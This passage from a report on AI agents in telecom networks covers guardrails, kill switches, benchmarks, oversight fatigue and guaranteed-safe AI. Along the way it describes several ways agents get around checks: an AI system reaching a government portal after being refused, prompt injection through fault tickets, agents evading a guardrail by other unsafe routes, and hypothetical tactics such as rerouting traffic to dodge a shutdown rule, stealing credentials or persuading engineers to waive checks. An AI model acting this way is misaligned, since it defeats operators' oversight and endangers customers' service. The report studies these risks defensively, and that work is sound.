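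All four would use a "knowledge plane", a machine-readable store of the network's parts, their dependencies, the operator's rules and the current state. The system would use it to check that each action is feasible and permitted before taking it. Engineers would set intents and limits and watch the system, but would no longer design or approve individual changes.

The two companies point out that changes made by people cause about 80% of major outages. This argument for autonomy is weaker than it seems, because people still design most changes and would cause most change-related outages even if they made fewer mistakes per change than software. Another weakness of the design is that the agent that proposes a remedy also evaluates it. Bilal and colleagues would give those jobs to separate components.

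The paper reports no results from a live network. In TM Forum's *Telstra's autonomous network vision is built on ODA*, Telstra said of its planned agents, "We are not there yet", because it still had to make sure their reasoning was accurate and predictable. In *Adapting agentic AI*, Ericsson likewise expects human oversight to remain essential as operators move to higher levels of autonomy.

### The operators' requirements

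The NGMN Alliance's August 2026 report is the fullest statement of what operators want from agents. It starts by requiring every agent to have an identity it can prove, a narrow role and only the access its task needs. The agent must break an intent down into specific technical actions and show that it has the right to perform each one. It receives permissions only when it needs them, and they expire after a set time.

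These limits have to hold even when an agent tries to get around them. Pearce mentions a recent incident in which an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was denied. In Fierce Network's interview *NGMN*, NGMN project leaders Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas say that agents need formal identities when several of them run on a live network, though a trial with a single agent can do without one. They add that NGMN doesn't know how far operators have implemented agent identities.

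NGMN also wants a policy engine, a program that applies the operator's rules, with guardrails on its input and output. The input guardrail checks that a request is valid, safe and secure before the engine processes it. The output guardrail checks the resulting commands before they reach the network, because a language model can generate a faulty command even after a sound decision.

### One repair before, during and after the action

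NGMN outlines a repair in which two agents disagree about the cause of a fault. Suppose customers in one town report failed calls. A cross-domain agent takes the ticket and asks a radio agent and a core agent to investigate. The radio agent attributes the failures, with low confidence, to new base station software and proposes restoring the old version. The core agent finds that a gateway, which connects phones to other networks, is dropping the town's calls. It proposes moving the town's traffic to a second gateway. The cross-domain agent chooses to move the traffic because the calls began to fail days after the software update but within a minute of a change to the gateway.

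**Before the action,** the core agent requests permission to move this town's traffic and receives it for 15 minutes. The policy engine applies the operator's rules, such as a rule that no gateway may exceed 80% capacity. A trial on a digital twin predicts the load on the second gateway after the move. The output guardrail then inspects the commands and would block one that moved every town's traffic by mistake. For a critical change, the operator may also require approval from an engineer or an automated certification step.

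During the action, software monitors both the agent and the network. If the agent sends a command outside its task or more calls start to fail, the software contains the agent and rolls the change back.

Afterwards, the cross-domain agent checks that calls are getting through. The core agent must leave a full log and an explanation of its decision, and the results of any audit go into its record.

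This sequence has many more checks than ETSI's specification for intents requires, but they all depend on what people have put into the rules and the twin. If the second gateway can't carry emergency calls, and neither the rules nor the twin cover emergency calls, the change could pass every check. A timed permission can also run out when only half the traffic has moved, which leaves the agent unable to finish the change or reverse it. The operator would need to reserve a separate permission for rollback, or use devices that revert by themselves, as routers do after an unconfirmed commit.

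### Stopping agents and extending their autonomy

Engineers must be able to stop an agent at any time, and the system should also stop it automatically when a KPI crosses a limit, the agent gets out of control or security fails. NGMN specifies that this kill switch must shut things down in an order that protects the live network and saves the logs and other operational data, rather than simply crash the system. In the gateway example, that could mean completing or reversing the current step before disconnecting the agent. Software outside the agent should carry out this sequence, because a faulty agent may not follow it.

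A spending limit can have the same effect as a badly designed kill switch. Operators pay for language models by the amount of text the models process. A company can tell an employee to stop using a model when the monthly budget runs out, but Reindl and Klas warn that cutting off an agent in charge of service quality could disrupt live services.

NGMN proposes that operators start agents in a supervised mode, even if the agents are capable of Level 4, and give them more autonomy as their record improves. The record would include measures such as the share of successful changes and the number of false alarms. Only a long record can show that failures are rare. After 100 changes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 changes without a failure. Success at restarting base stations is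 also little evidence that an agent can safely change a firewall.

The record can also go out of date. NGMN wants an agent to keep the same identity throughout its life so that its history stays attached to it. But if the supplier replaces the underlying language model, the earlier history describes a different system. NGMN recognises a similar problem with agents that continue learning after deployment, which may no longer meet the requirements for a certification they once passed. Operators could address both problems by tying each record to a specific version of the agent and returning new versions to supervised mode.

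### Simulation instead of formal proof

Throughout its report, NGMN asks for trials on digital twins, which the conclusion describes as "mandatory validation layers" for agents' behaviour and decisions. NGMN also asks for policy checks, sandbox tests and certification, and for suppliers to provide verifiable evidence that their agents are safe. It does not ask for formal proof that a change will preserve an invariant.

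This is a little surprising, because NGMN also says that mobile networks demand "strict safety guarantees", which simulation alone can't provide. Operators have no practical way to prove much more about radio performance, but they can prove more about routes, filters and physical connections, as Statesman and Hoyan show. An operator could add a formal check of these to NGMN's policy engine without changing the rest of the framework.

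NGMN identifies twelve gaps in the industry's current work, although it allows that others may already be closing some of them. Five concern how agents work together:

- Standards bodies and open-source projects work too separately.
- Agents from different suppliers have no widely adopted protocol suited to telecoms.
- They have no standard way to share what they know about a situation.
- Their information models don't match.
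- No vendor-neutral layer translates each manufacturer's alarms and settings into common terms.

Three more concern control: security and identity across domains, the tools engineers use to supervise agents, and the testing and governance of agents over their lifetime. The other four are practical. Operators lack guidance on costs and staffing, on running agents in very large networks, and on how many agents a task needs. They also lack a standard method for building agents with little programming.

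NGMN says that many of the dashboards engineers would use to communicate intents, approve decisions or intervene don't exist yet. This is a particular problem for Level 4, because an engineer can't usefully be "on the loop" without a clear view of what the agents are doing.

### Two tests of agents that configure networks

Researchers have tested how well agents configure networks without such guardrails. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks on emulated networks. They wrote 96 task templates, each with five versions that used different addresses and settings. An agent had up to 20 turns in which to read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics, wait or submit its work. It solved the task only if the network then passed every hidden test of its behaviour.

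The team ran four models on all 480 tasks, with and without extended reasoning, for 3,840 runs. "Wrongly submitted" in the table means the agent changed the configuration and submitted its work, but at least one test failed.

| Model | Solved, without reasoning | Solved, with reasoning | Wrongly submitted, without reasoning | Wrongly submitted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 46.0% |
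| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% | 3.3% | 9.8% |

The best setup, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning, passed 96.1% of the individual tests on average but failed at least one test in about 15% of tasks. Extended reasoning made this model worse, partly because of how it handled errors. In 7.9% of runs, it submitted without trying to configure anything. In some of these runs, it had sent several actions in one turn, which the interface doesn't allow, and submitted instead of correcting the mistake.

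The submissions also show why an agent shouldn't be the only judge of its own repair. Even in the best setup, about 4% of submissions were wrong. With Qwen3-32B, about half were wrong with reasoning enabled and about 70% without it. In about 12% of its runs, the best setup made the opposite error, configuring the network correctly but running out of turns before submitting.

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) used only five tasks but allowed up to 100 turns and 30 minutes for each. The tasks ranged from basic routing on four routers to expert problems with BGP, the protocol for exchanging routes between networks. Each model made 75 attempts. The paper defines a "meltdown" as a run with at least one of five warning signs, such as repeating a command four times in a row or issuing three destructive commands within a span of five commands.

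| Model | Successful runs | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 12.0% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 6.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.3% | 24.0% |

GPT-5 succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts at the basic task, 4 of 30 at the intermediate tasks and 5 of 30 at the expert tasks. (The paper gives 25 attempts per task, but its totals and percentages fit 15.) GPT-5 had the most meltdowns partly because it attempted more. Llama-3.3 stopped after an average of 3.6 turns, which left little time for a meltdown. The monitoring that NGMN wants could detect three destructive commands in quick succession, but on a live network the first might already have disconnected customers.

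Twabi and colleagues conclude that none of the four models they tested is ready to automate a production network. That is a fair judgement of those models, but GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. The higher scores in *NetConfArena* also suggest this, though the two benchmarks use different tasks and can't be compared directly.

Both benchmarks let agents change the emulated network directly, so the results roughly indicate how many faulty configurations guardrails would have to catch. At the best success rate in *NetConfArena*, 1,000 tasks would produce 148 incomplete or faulty configurations. A check that blocked 94% of them, as Aether did with the faulty changes in its eight scenarios, would let about nine through. The real number could be higher, because the hidden tests check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them. Liu and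 colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass every test and still have broken a connection elsewhere in the network.

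## How far operators have gone and why they keep humans in the approval path

Most networks are well short of Level 4 in every survey, but estimates of how far short vary. In TM Forum's March 2026 report, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, according to Fierce Network. The survey covered 125 people at 80 companies, so the two-point rise amounts to two or three people and could easily be due to chance.

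Tejas Rao, managing director at the consultancy Accenture, gave a much gloomier figure in an interview for Fierce Network's *Accenture*, saying about 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 study with TM Forum, found only 38% at those levels. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* and Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* report two further surveys.

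| Survey | Who answered | Current level | Expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM Forum, 2026 | 125 people at 80 companies | 21% at Level 3 or above | – |
| Accenture, 2026 | "A few hundred" executives | 79% at Level 0 or 1 | 22% expect Level 4 by 2030, and 10% Level 5 |
| IBM, 2025 | 200 executives in six countries | 38% at Level 0 or 1, 28% at Level 3 or above | 22% expect Level 4 by 2028 |
| GSMA Intelligence | Operators | More than two thirds at Level 2 or below | Most expect Level 4 around 2030 |
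| Bain | Operators | 20% at Level 4 or 5 in selected domains | – |

Bain's figure counts single domains, which is why it looks inconsistent with IBM's survey, where only 6% of respondents reported Level 4 for their organisation. Orange, for example, runs its service for linking business customers' offices at Level 4, but its mobile network may be at a different level.

The samples also differ. IBM's covered the US, the UK, Germany, India, Singapore and Australia, but not China, home to some of the most advanced operators. The self-assessed ANLET scores that Bain analysed had the opposite bias, with no North American operators in the initial data.

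Respondents rate their own companies, and some may rate them too highly. Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet, which sells automation software, said operators publicly claim to be between Levels 3 and 4. One very large North American carrier had privately admitted to being between Levels 1 and 2, according to Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026). Blue Planet, IBM and Accenture all earn money by helping operators automate, so they have some interest in finding that operators are behind.

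Accenture's 79% deserves particular caution because the company's *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), based on a survey of 250 executives, omits it and places operators in the "intermediate stages" of the scale. About a third of those executives expected Level 4 or 5 by 2030, which matches the combined 22% and 10% from the interview, so the report and the interview probably draw on the same survey.

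Even so, in all four surveys of whole companies, at least two thirds of operators are at Level 2 or below, where any closed loops follow fixed rules and cover only specific parts of the network.

Expectations have changed little. Capgemini (2024) found that 61% of operators aimed to reach at least Level 3 by 2028, and in IBM's survey, 65% expected to reach it by that year.

### Outages and liability

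*Human operator trust in autonomic functionalities* (Liinasuo, Karvonen and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 33 non-managerial network staff at two telecom companies. Their distrust came mainly from expecting the automation to fail. More recently, Ericsson's Anders Vestergren said in Fierce Network's *Telcos want autonomous networks, but Ericsson says trust remains key hurdle* that trust is a bigger obstacle than the AI, the data or the tools, because operators need confidence in an algorithm before people step out of the loop.

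Operators respond by automating where a mistake can do little further harm. Rakuten Symphony's *Let the machine convince you* (2025), by a former leader of Rakuten Mobile's operations, says that few operators let AI act alone and that operators commonly use automation for recovery when the network is already down. Verizon's Michael Hanson told the IBM Institute for Business Value that people stay in the loop for decisions that "aren't yet deterministic". Once measurements show that an action consistently has the right result, Verizon moves it to a monitored closed loop. This rule makes sense for frequent repairs, but a rare change may never happen often enough to show consistent results.

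There is less direct evidence about liability. The clearest example is Optus, which the Australian regulator took to court even though Nokia's engineers carried out the upgrade. An operator whose supplier's agent caused an outage could probably expect the same treatment. IBM also found that regulatory limits help keep many domains at Level 3.

### Decisions that engineers can't follow

Ali Tizghadam, chief automation architect at the Canadian operator TELUS, told IBM that explainability and transparency had been essential to changing how its staff think about running the network. Research outside telecoms supports this. *Understanding is key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied a safety-critical system in real use and found that people's understanding of the automation mattered most to their trust in it, whereas laboratory studies have usually found reliability to be the main factor.

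*Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022) followed Ericsson's introduction of a tool that uses machine learning to assign bug reports to teams. Interviewees described several wrong assignments that had lowered engineers' trust. They also raised the question of who benefits from the tool and who bears the consequences of its errors. A misdirected bug report only wastes a team's time, so engineers would presumably be less forgiving of a tool that cut off customers.

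Language-model agents set this process back. Gabriele Di Piazza, also of Blue Planet, told Fierce Network that operators could validate older machine-learning systems over time. He said that because agents generate their own configurations and can compound errors, "you need to restart the level of trust". An explanation helps only if it is accurate, since a clear account of a wrong decision may make an engineer more likely to approve that decision.

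### Data, suppliers and skills

In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 61% of respondents found data quality "very challenging", and 60% said the same of integration across domains. The shares were 45% for data in separate silos, 44% for the lack of a clear architecture or path to Level 4, and 36% for a shortage of AI skills. More than half also said their older software processes didn't suit AI. In Accenture's survey, 81% called data quality the biggest challenge.

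Susan White of the software supplier Netcracker told Fierce Network that many operators have several equipment inventories that are out of date and don't match, so an agent that reads them gets incorrect information. The same records often feed the digital twin or policy engine that checks the agent. If the inventory lists a backup link that engineers removed last year, the agent may rely on that link and the check may approve the plan. Perhaps only a person who remembers the removal would catch the mistake, which is a good reason to keep human approval until the records are accurate.

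Domains from different suppliers add to the problem. According to IBM, agents lack standard interfaces for sharing intents and measurements, so a closed loop in one domain can't easily take account of another. An engineer who approves changes across domains partly fills that gap.

Hiring is also difficult. In Accenture's survey, 77% of executives said it was significantly difficult to hire AI talent, and 51% had trouble retraining their existing staff. Fear for jobs is harder to measure. The staff Liinasuo and colleagues interviewed saw an advantage in automation because it would free them for more demanding work. But the acting chief technology officer of the Norwegian operator Telenor has described a long-term ideal of a network that runs like an automated car factory with 20 employees. Engineers who hear that may be less willing to help automate their own work.

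### Security and uncertain returns

An agent that can change the network is also a target. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. A customer's fault ticket might include a line telling the agent to open a port on a firewall, and a badly protected agent might obey. TM Forum expects risks to grow as operators adopt common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other. Security is also a reason to automate, since attacks can move faster than staff can respond. Security was the most widely implemented use among IBM's respondents at Levels 3 and 4, with 69% reporting partial or full deployment.

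Many domains stay at Level 3 because going further wouldn't pay, according to IBM. Roberto Kung of Orange said it "doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere". Operators at Levels 3 and 4 estimated a 19% return on their investment in autonomy, compared with 13% for other operators. These are executives' own estimates, and companies with better data and more money may both automate more and earn more from it. For a domain with few faults, keeping an engineer's approval may be cheaper than building the software to replace it.

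### Approval without scrutiny

Human approval helps only if the reviewer examines what they approve. AT&T's software scheduled more than 7 million changes in three years, or about 6,400 a day. At five minutes per change, AT&T would need 67 reviewers a day, each approving 96 changes in an eight-hour shift.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation". Reviewers come to trust the software's output and stop forming their own view, repeated requests wear down their attention, and eventually they may lose the skills to judge the work. This can go unnoticed until something fails.

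The best evidence on agents comes from programming. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Network engineers have more training and formal procedures, so these proportions may not apply to them. But a request that shows forty lines of router configuration also fails to show the effect of the change. A request that said "this moves the hospital's traffic to R3" would be easier to judge.

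Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C requests, then becomes less reliable:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − C))

With C at 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to 50% by the 50th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. When the software sent all 125 test actions for approval, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest automatically, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending more actions for approval therefore made the system less safe, but this result follows from the assumed rate at which reviewers tire, and nobody has yet fitted that curve to real reviewers. Both failure rates would be unacceptable on a network.

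AI companies have drawn a similar conclusion from practice. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness of human approval, and Microsoft argued for asking people to approve only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Microsoft's approach depends on classifying each action correctly, which did not happen at Optus.

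Operators can also change the reviewers' working conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, including work without AI, and sharing long reviews among several people. It also suggests removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and not letting people grant approvals they benefit from. In a network, for example, a manager whose upgrade is a month late shouldn't approve it.

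### Proving what an agent did

News broke in September 2026 that an AI system had gained access to an Australian government portal after being refused. On 30 September, TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). In November, Pearce wrote that TM Forum aims to "turn trust into proof", and asked how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if the operator can't prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits.

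Its members had started on this before the incident. TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes a project shown at the association's DTW Ignite event in June 2026. The project's four parts are identity, policy, observability and evidence. Identity and policy serve the same purpose as the agent identities and limited permissions that NGMN wants. Observability lets engineers follow commands through every agent and tool involved, and evidence is a record of critical actions for auditors.

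TM Forum's *If you can't prove it, you can't sell it* describes a narrower project, in which AI proposes changes to access rules. Software tries each proposal in a dry run, and a person must approve the high-risk ones. The log records who made each request, their role and permissions, the target, the outcome and the rule behind the decision. TM Forum is also working with Accenture on a certification for trustworthy AI governance, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*.

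These records can establish what an agent did if software outside the agent keeps them. They are less reliable as evidence of why it acted, because a language model's account of its reasoning may omit what led to the action. They also do not show that a permitted action was safe. A complete log of the Optus upgrade would have shown an engineer following an approved procedure exactly. Of the four parts, only identity and policy can stop a harmful command. The evidence is still useful afterwards for settling liability and deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy.

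### The cost of waiting

Slow repairs harm customers too. Only 26% of the operators in Accenture's survey believed that their processes quickly isolate and recover from outages. The Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison uses agents to manage faults in the parts of its network that account for 80% of incidents. It reports 19% fewer incidents, 20% faster repairs and 56% fewer hours of lost service, according to TM Forum's *ANL4 deployment at scale is limited until it can be trusted*. Fewer incidents and faster repairs would together cut lost hours by only about 35%, which would still be a large benefit to customers. To explain the rest of the drop, either the agents prevented the longest outages or something else helped.

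Operators can get some of this benefit while keeping human approval. One Asia-Pacific operator told IBM that fault-diagnosis software had cut the time to process each fault by 20 minutes. The software finds the cause and location, and an engineer can still choose the repair.

Where approval itself causes the delay, an operator can compare the harm it prevents with the harm of waiting. Approval is worthwhile if

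q × H > n × d

Here q is the share of proposed repairs that would do harm and that the reviewer would stop, H is the harm from one such repair in customer-hours, n is the number of customers without service, and d is the delay in hours. Suppose 4,000 customers have no service and approval takes 15 minutes, so waiting adds 1,000 customer-hours of lost service. Suppose also that a careful reviewer would stop one proposed repair in a hundred.

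A bad base station restart would keep those customers offline for another hour, so approval prevents an average of 40 customer-hours of harm, and the operator should let the software act. A bad change to a central router could cut off 2 million people for five hours, so approval prevents an average of 100,000 customer-hours of harm. But a reviewer who approves everything stops no harmful repairs, so q is zero and approval only adds delay, even for the router.

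## What the cases share and how they compare with guaranteed-safe AI

A reviewer who approves a network change needs to know what the change would do and which results are acceptable. Much of that knowledge exists only in the reviewer's head. Under guaranteed-safe AI, developers must write both down as mathematics, so that software can do the checking and other people can audit the result.

### Degrees of guarantee

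Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the proposal's three components by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the lowest grade is having no explicit model. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks next, followed by software that learns to generate causal models, which developers can test against published science. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher. The next grade is for models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws, which may leave out detail but never rule out something that could really happen. At the highest grade, the guarantee would hold in every possible world, so it wouldn't depend on a particular model.

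Specifications range from none, to rules that software learns from people's judgements, to a complete formal account of what people want in every situation. Verification ranges from not measuring safety, to tests and automated searches for failures, to limits on the probability of harm, to proof.

A formal check of the four-router network would rank high on these scales for its verifier and for its world model, which experts can read and audit. Its specification is precise but covers only one connection. RouteNet, the neural network that predicts delay for Aether, ranks near the bottom of the scale for world models.

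The design also needs a fallback for when the system can't find an action it can certify. That could be a simpler controller that has already passed verification, or an orderly shutdown.

The proposal concerns AI in general and is newer than Statesman, Hoyan and Ericsson's tilt shield. Its clearest direct link to networks is a funding programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application. The programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, lists telecommunication networks as one possible application, along with energy networks and clinical trials.

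### The cases side by side

The table describes ten cases in the proposal's terms. "Last word" means whoever can change the rule or decide in spite of the result.

| Case | Proposer | World model | Specification | Verifier | If the change fails | Last word | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP self-organizing functions | Tuning algorithm | None | Operator's range and minimum time | Range check | The setting stays within its range | Engineers, who set the range | Threshold |
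| Statesman | Applications | Map of switches and links | Two invariants | Checker | Refusal with a reason | Engineers, who write the invariants | Proof over a model |
| Ericsson's tilt shield | Learned controller | Probabilities estimated from simulator logs | Temporal-logic formula | Model checker | The shield blocks the action | Engineers, who can relax the formula | Proof over an estimated model, with a risk threshold |
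| Twin-based xApp arbiter | Two xApps | Radio twin | Utility score | Arbiter | Return to the best power level measured so far | Operator, which sets the weight on energy | Threshold |
| Aether | Engineers or other software | Twin built from configurations | Test plan from a language model | Batfish and other tools, run by an agent | The engineer revises the change | The person who reads the report | Tests, some of them exact |
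| Hoyan | Engineers | Calculated routes and traffic | Formal requirements | Comparison of the calculation with the requirements | The engineer gets a counterexample | Engineers, who write the requirements | Proof over a model, for the conditions it calculates |
| Lumi | Engineer, through a chatbot | None | What the engineer meant | The same engineer | Lumi asks for the words it missed | The same engineer | Human judgement |
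| Confirmed commit | Engineer or program | None | Whatever the sender checks | The sender, with a timer on the device | The device restores the old settings | The sender | Test with a time limit |
| AT&T field trials | Engineers | Prediction from a control group | Limits on KPI changes | Statistical comparison | Engineers halt the rollout, then undo or patch it | Engineers | Test on a sample, with a threshold |
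| NGMN framework (proposed) | AI agents | Digital twin | Operator's policies | Policy engine and output guardrail | The guardrail blocks the command | Engineers, who can stop the agent | Tests and rule checks |

Whether operators can prove a change's effects or only measure or predict them depends more on what is being changed than on who proposes the change. For example, replacing a hand-written tuning algorithm with an AI agent wouldn't make it easier to prove things about radio coverage. Proofs appear where software can calculate the consequences from a map or from configurations. The tilt shield is a partial exception, since its proof concerns probabilities estimated from a simulator. Elsewhere, operators mostly measure or predict the result and compare it with a limit.

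In all ten cases, the checker examines the change rather than the program that produced it, as the guaranteed-safe AI framework allows. An operator can therefore replace an old script with a language model and keep the same checker.

Where the cases fall furthest short is in the number that is supposed to come with the guarantee. A bound on the real risk needs two parts:

P(violation) ≤ P(violation if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

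A proof over a model reduces the first part to zero but leaves the second unknown. Suppose an operator checks a hundred changes a week and its model is wrong for one change in 2,000. The operator could then approve two or three harmful changes a year, even with a perfect verifier. Hoyan and the xApp arbiter both gather evidence about model error by comparing predictions with measurements, but neither uses this evidence to estimate a probability. The other systems with a world model would need similar records before anyone could state a quantitative guarantee for the live network.

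Most of the checks also rely on leaving the network unchanged as the safe fallback. This makes sense for a planned upgrade, which can wait a day, but less so during a fault, when the current state may already violate the specification and each minute without a repair harms customers. A checker for repairs should therefore compare the proposed change with doing nothing. A utility score can rank two bad states, which yes-or-no invariants can't do, but it also allows trade-offs that an invariant would forbid.

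### The operators' four requirements

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, approach the problem from the operator's side. They set four requirements for automation that uses language models:

1. The component that proposes a change has no authority to commit it.
2. Each proposed action takes a form that software can check against policies, invariants and the settings a device accepts.
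3. The operator can deploy the change in a controlled way, monitor it and recover if it goes wrong.
4. Audit records link each request to its inputs, the results of the checks, the actions taken and the outcome.

The system must also fail safely when measurements are missing, a tool is unavailable or the intent is ambiguous.

Statesman does well on separation and checkable actions, but its published design has no staged rollout. The confirmed commit provides recovery but doesn't require separation, because the same sender can propose and confirm a change. Self-organizing functions apply their own changes and tend to keep no record of them, so they fall short on separation and auditing. NGMN's framework covers all four requirements, but it is still a proposal.

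These requirements concern the process around a change, while guaranteed-safe AI concerns the strength of the evidence for it. An operator needs both, because a system could meet all four requirements with a check that only looks for syntax errors, and a system with flawless proofs might have no way to recover if its world model turned out to be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence doesn't yet support giving language-model agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. They rate 15 systems that use language models by how much control each has. Eight are at the lowest level and six are at the next. Only Meta's Confucius rates higher, because it can carry out approved workflows, but the agent itself doesn't have the authority to commit changes.

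They also recommend that operators recheck the evidence whenever a model, workflow or policy changes. A guaranteed-safe system would need its proofs rechecked after the same changes.

### Where networks suit the proposal

A wired network is about as favourable a setting as any for guaranteed-safe AI. Routers forward packets by rules that people wrote and a program can read in full, whereas no one can read out the full state of a living organism or an economy. Many important properties are also short and precise, such as "no packet travels in a loop" or "every rack can reach the border routers". Changes normally pass through a management system, which is an obvious place for an operator to check them.

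Networks have another advantage that is easy to overlook. If engineers doubt a model of a router, they can run the router's software in an emulator and compare. Protogeros and colleagues use this comparison to repair their verifier. For each configuration and set of working links, they ask two questions:

- Does the model allow the routes that the reference network chose?
- Does it rule out all others?

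If the model forbids a route that R1 really uses, a proof could miss a fault on that route. Allowing a route that R1 would never choose may cause false alarms, but it won't make the verifier miss a fault. A safety check can therefore tolerate a model that allows too much. ARIA takes the same approach when it asks its theory teams to "soundly over approximate" the systems they model. However, a verifier whose model allows far too much would reject nearly every change.

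### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these advantages disappear outside the wired part of the network, because crowds, traffic and radio obstacles follow no written rules. "Good coverage" is also harder to define than "A can reach B", because someone has to choose a minimum signal strength, the share of the area that must reach it and the period over which to measure.

Even for the wired part, Protogeros and colleagues say that no written source fully describes what a network does, because manufacturers depart from the standards and behaviour changes between software releases. In one of their experiments, a router preferred its own routes because of an attribute that it never sent to other routers and that the standards don't specify. They also cite a survey in which network operators' most common reason for not using verification tools was that the tools didn't support the protocols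 and features on their networks. As a result, most networks remain unverified even though their rules are mostly written down, so formal checks will probably spread more slowly where fewer rules are written down.

A correct model can also be too slow to use. Two coding agents in the same experiments each wrote a model of one routing feature, and both models gave the same answers. On a network of 18 routers, one model took 0.16 seconds to prove that traffic would survive any single link failure. The other hadn't finished after 20 minutes, because it included many paths that couldn't exist in the network. The agent that wrote the slower model cut its time to 0.4 seconds after being told to make it scale.

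Models of routes and filters also leave out hardware faults and software crashes, which staged rollout and monitoring have to catch.

The hardest problem for the comparison is a capable agent that keeps looking for a way around the check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifications and checks for language-model agents. In one study of agents carrying out transactions, the guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes to the goal, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding needs replication, and they give seven of their nine main claims their lowest certainty rating.

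A network agent could do something similar. If a rule stops the agent from shutting down a link, it might raise the link's routing cost until no traffic uses the link. A rule that only forbids the shutdown command would miss this, but an invariant on the resulting network can catch it if the model includes routing. Operators should write rules about outcomes where they can, and keep lists of forbidden commands as an extra precaution.

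Feedback on rejected changes creates a related risk. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a proposal that fails goes back to the component that proposed it, with the reasons. This helps an agent correct a mistake, but it also gives the agent more chances to get a faulty change past the check. If a checker misses 6% of faulty changes and each attempt is independent, an agent that submits ten different faulty versions has a 46% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of attempts, then sending the whole series to an engineer, would reduce this risk.

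Checking proposed configurations against invariants doesn't help if the agent bypasses the check. It might find an engineer's password and log in to a router directly, or persuade the engineer to waive the check. A guaranteed-safe system is supposed to have a world model that covers all relevant effects of the AI's outputs, including what people do after reading them. None of the network models in the table comes close to this. Operators instead rely on separate credentials and limited permissions, which are ordinary security measures with their own gaps. Bypassing the check is hardly a concern with a tuning algorithm that can only set one number, but it is a serious concern with an agent that can write code and send messages.

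### The critics and the replies

The best-known objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that nobody can build a good enough model of the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that we are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates mostly dismiss them.

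In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology. He says a proposal that depends on modelling the human body would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce formally verified software but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because a developer that gave up generally capable AI and used only verified software couldn't compete.

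Supporters concede that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty. They reply that more powerful adversaries will make strong guarantees more necessary, and that AI will become much better at the mathematics involved. Recent progress supports the prediction about mathematics. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of famous open problems, and coding agents can extend a network verifier with little effort. But easier proofs don't help with Dickson's objection about the starting conditions, because a better prover will still reach the wrong conclusion from an out-of-date inventory.

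Max Tegmark defends the approach in *Provably Safe AI* with a small example. A neural network learned to add numbers, and an automated method turned what the network had learned into readable Python code. The team then used Dafny, a language for formal verification, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark argues that governments should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as they ban the sale of drugs without them.

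This example differs from the network cases because it verifies the learned program itself. Addition also has a complete definition, so the proof needs no model of the outside world. An operator might, for instance, use the method to prove that a small learned controller never sets a power level above a limit. The operator would still need a radio model to show that customers had coverage at the permitted levels.

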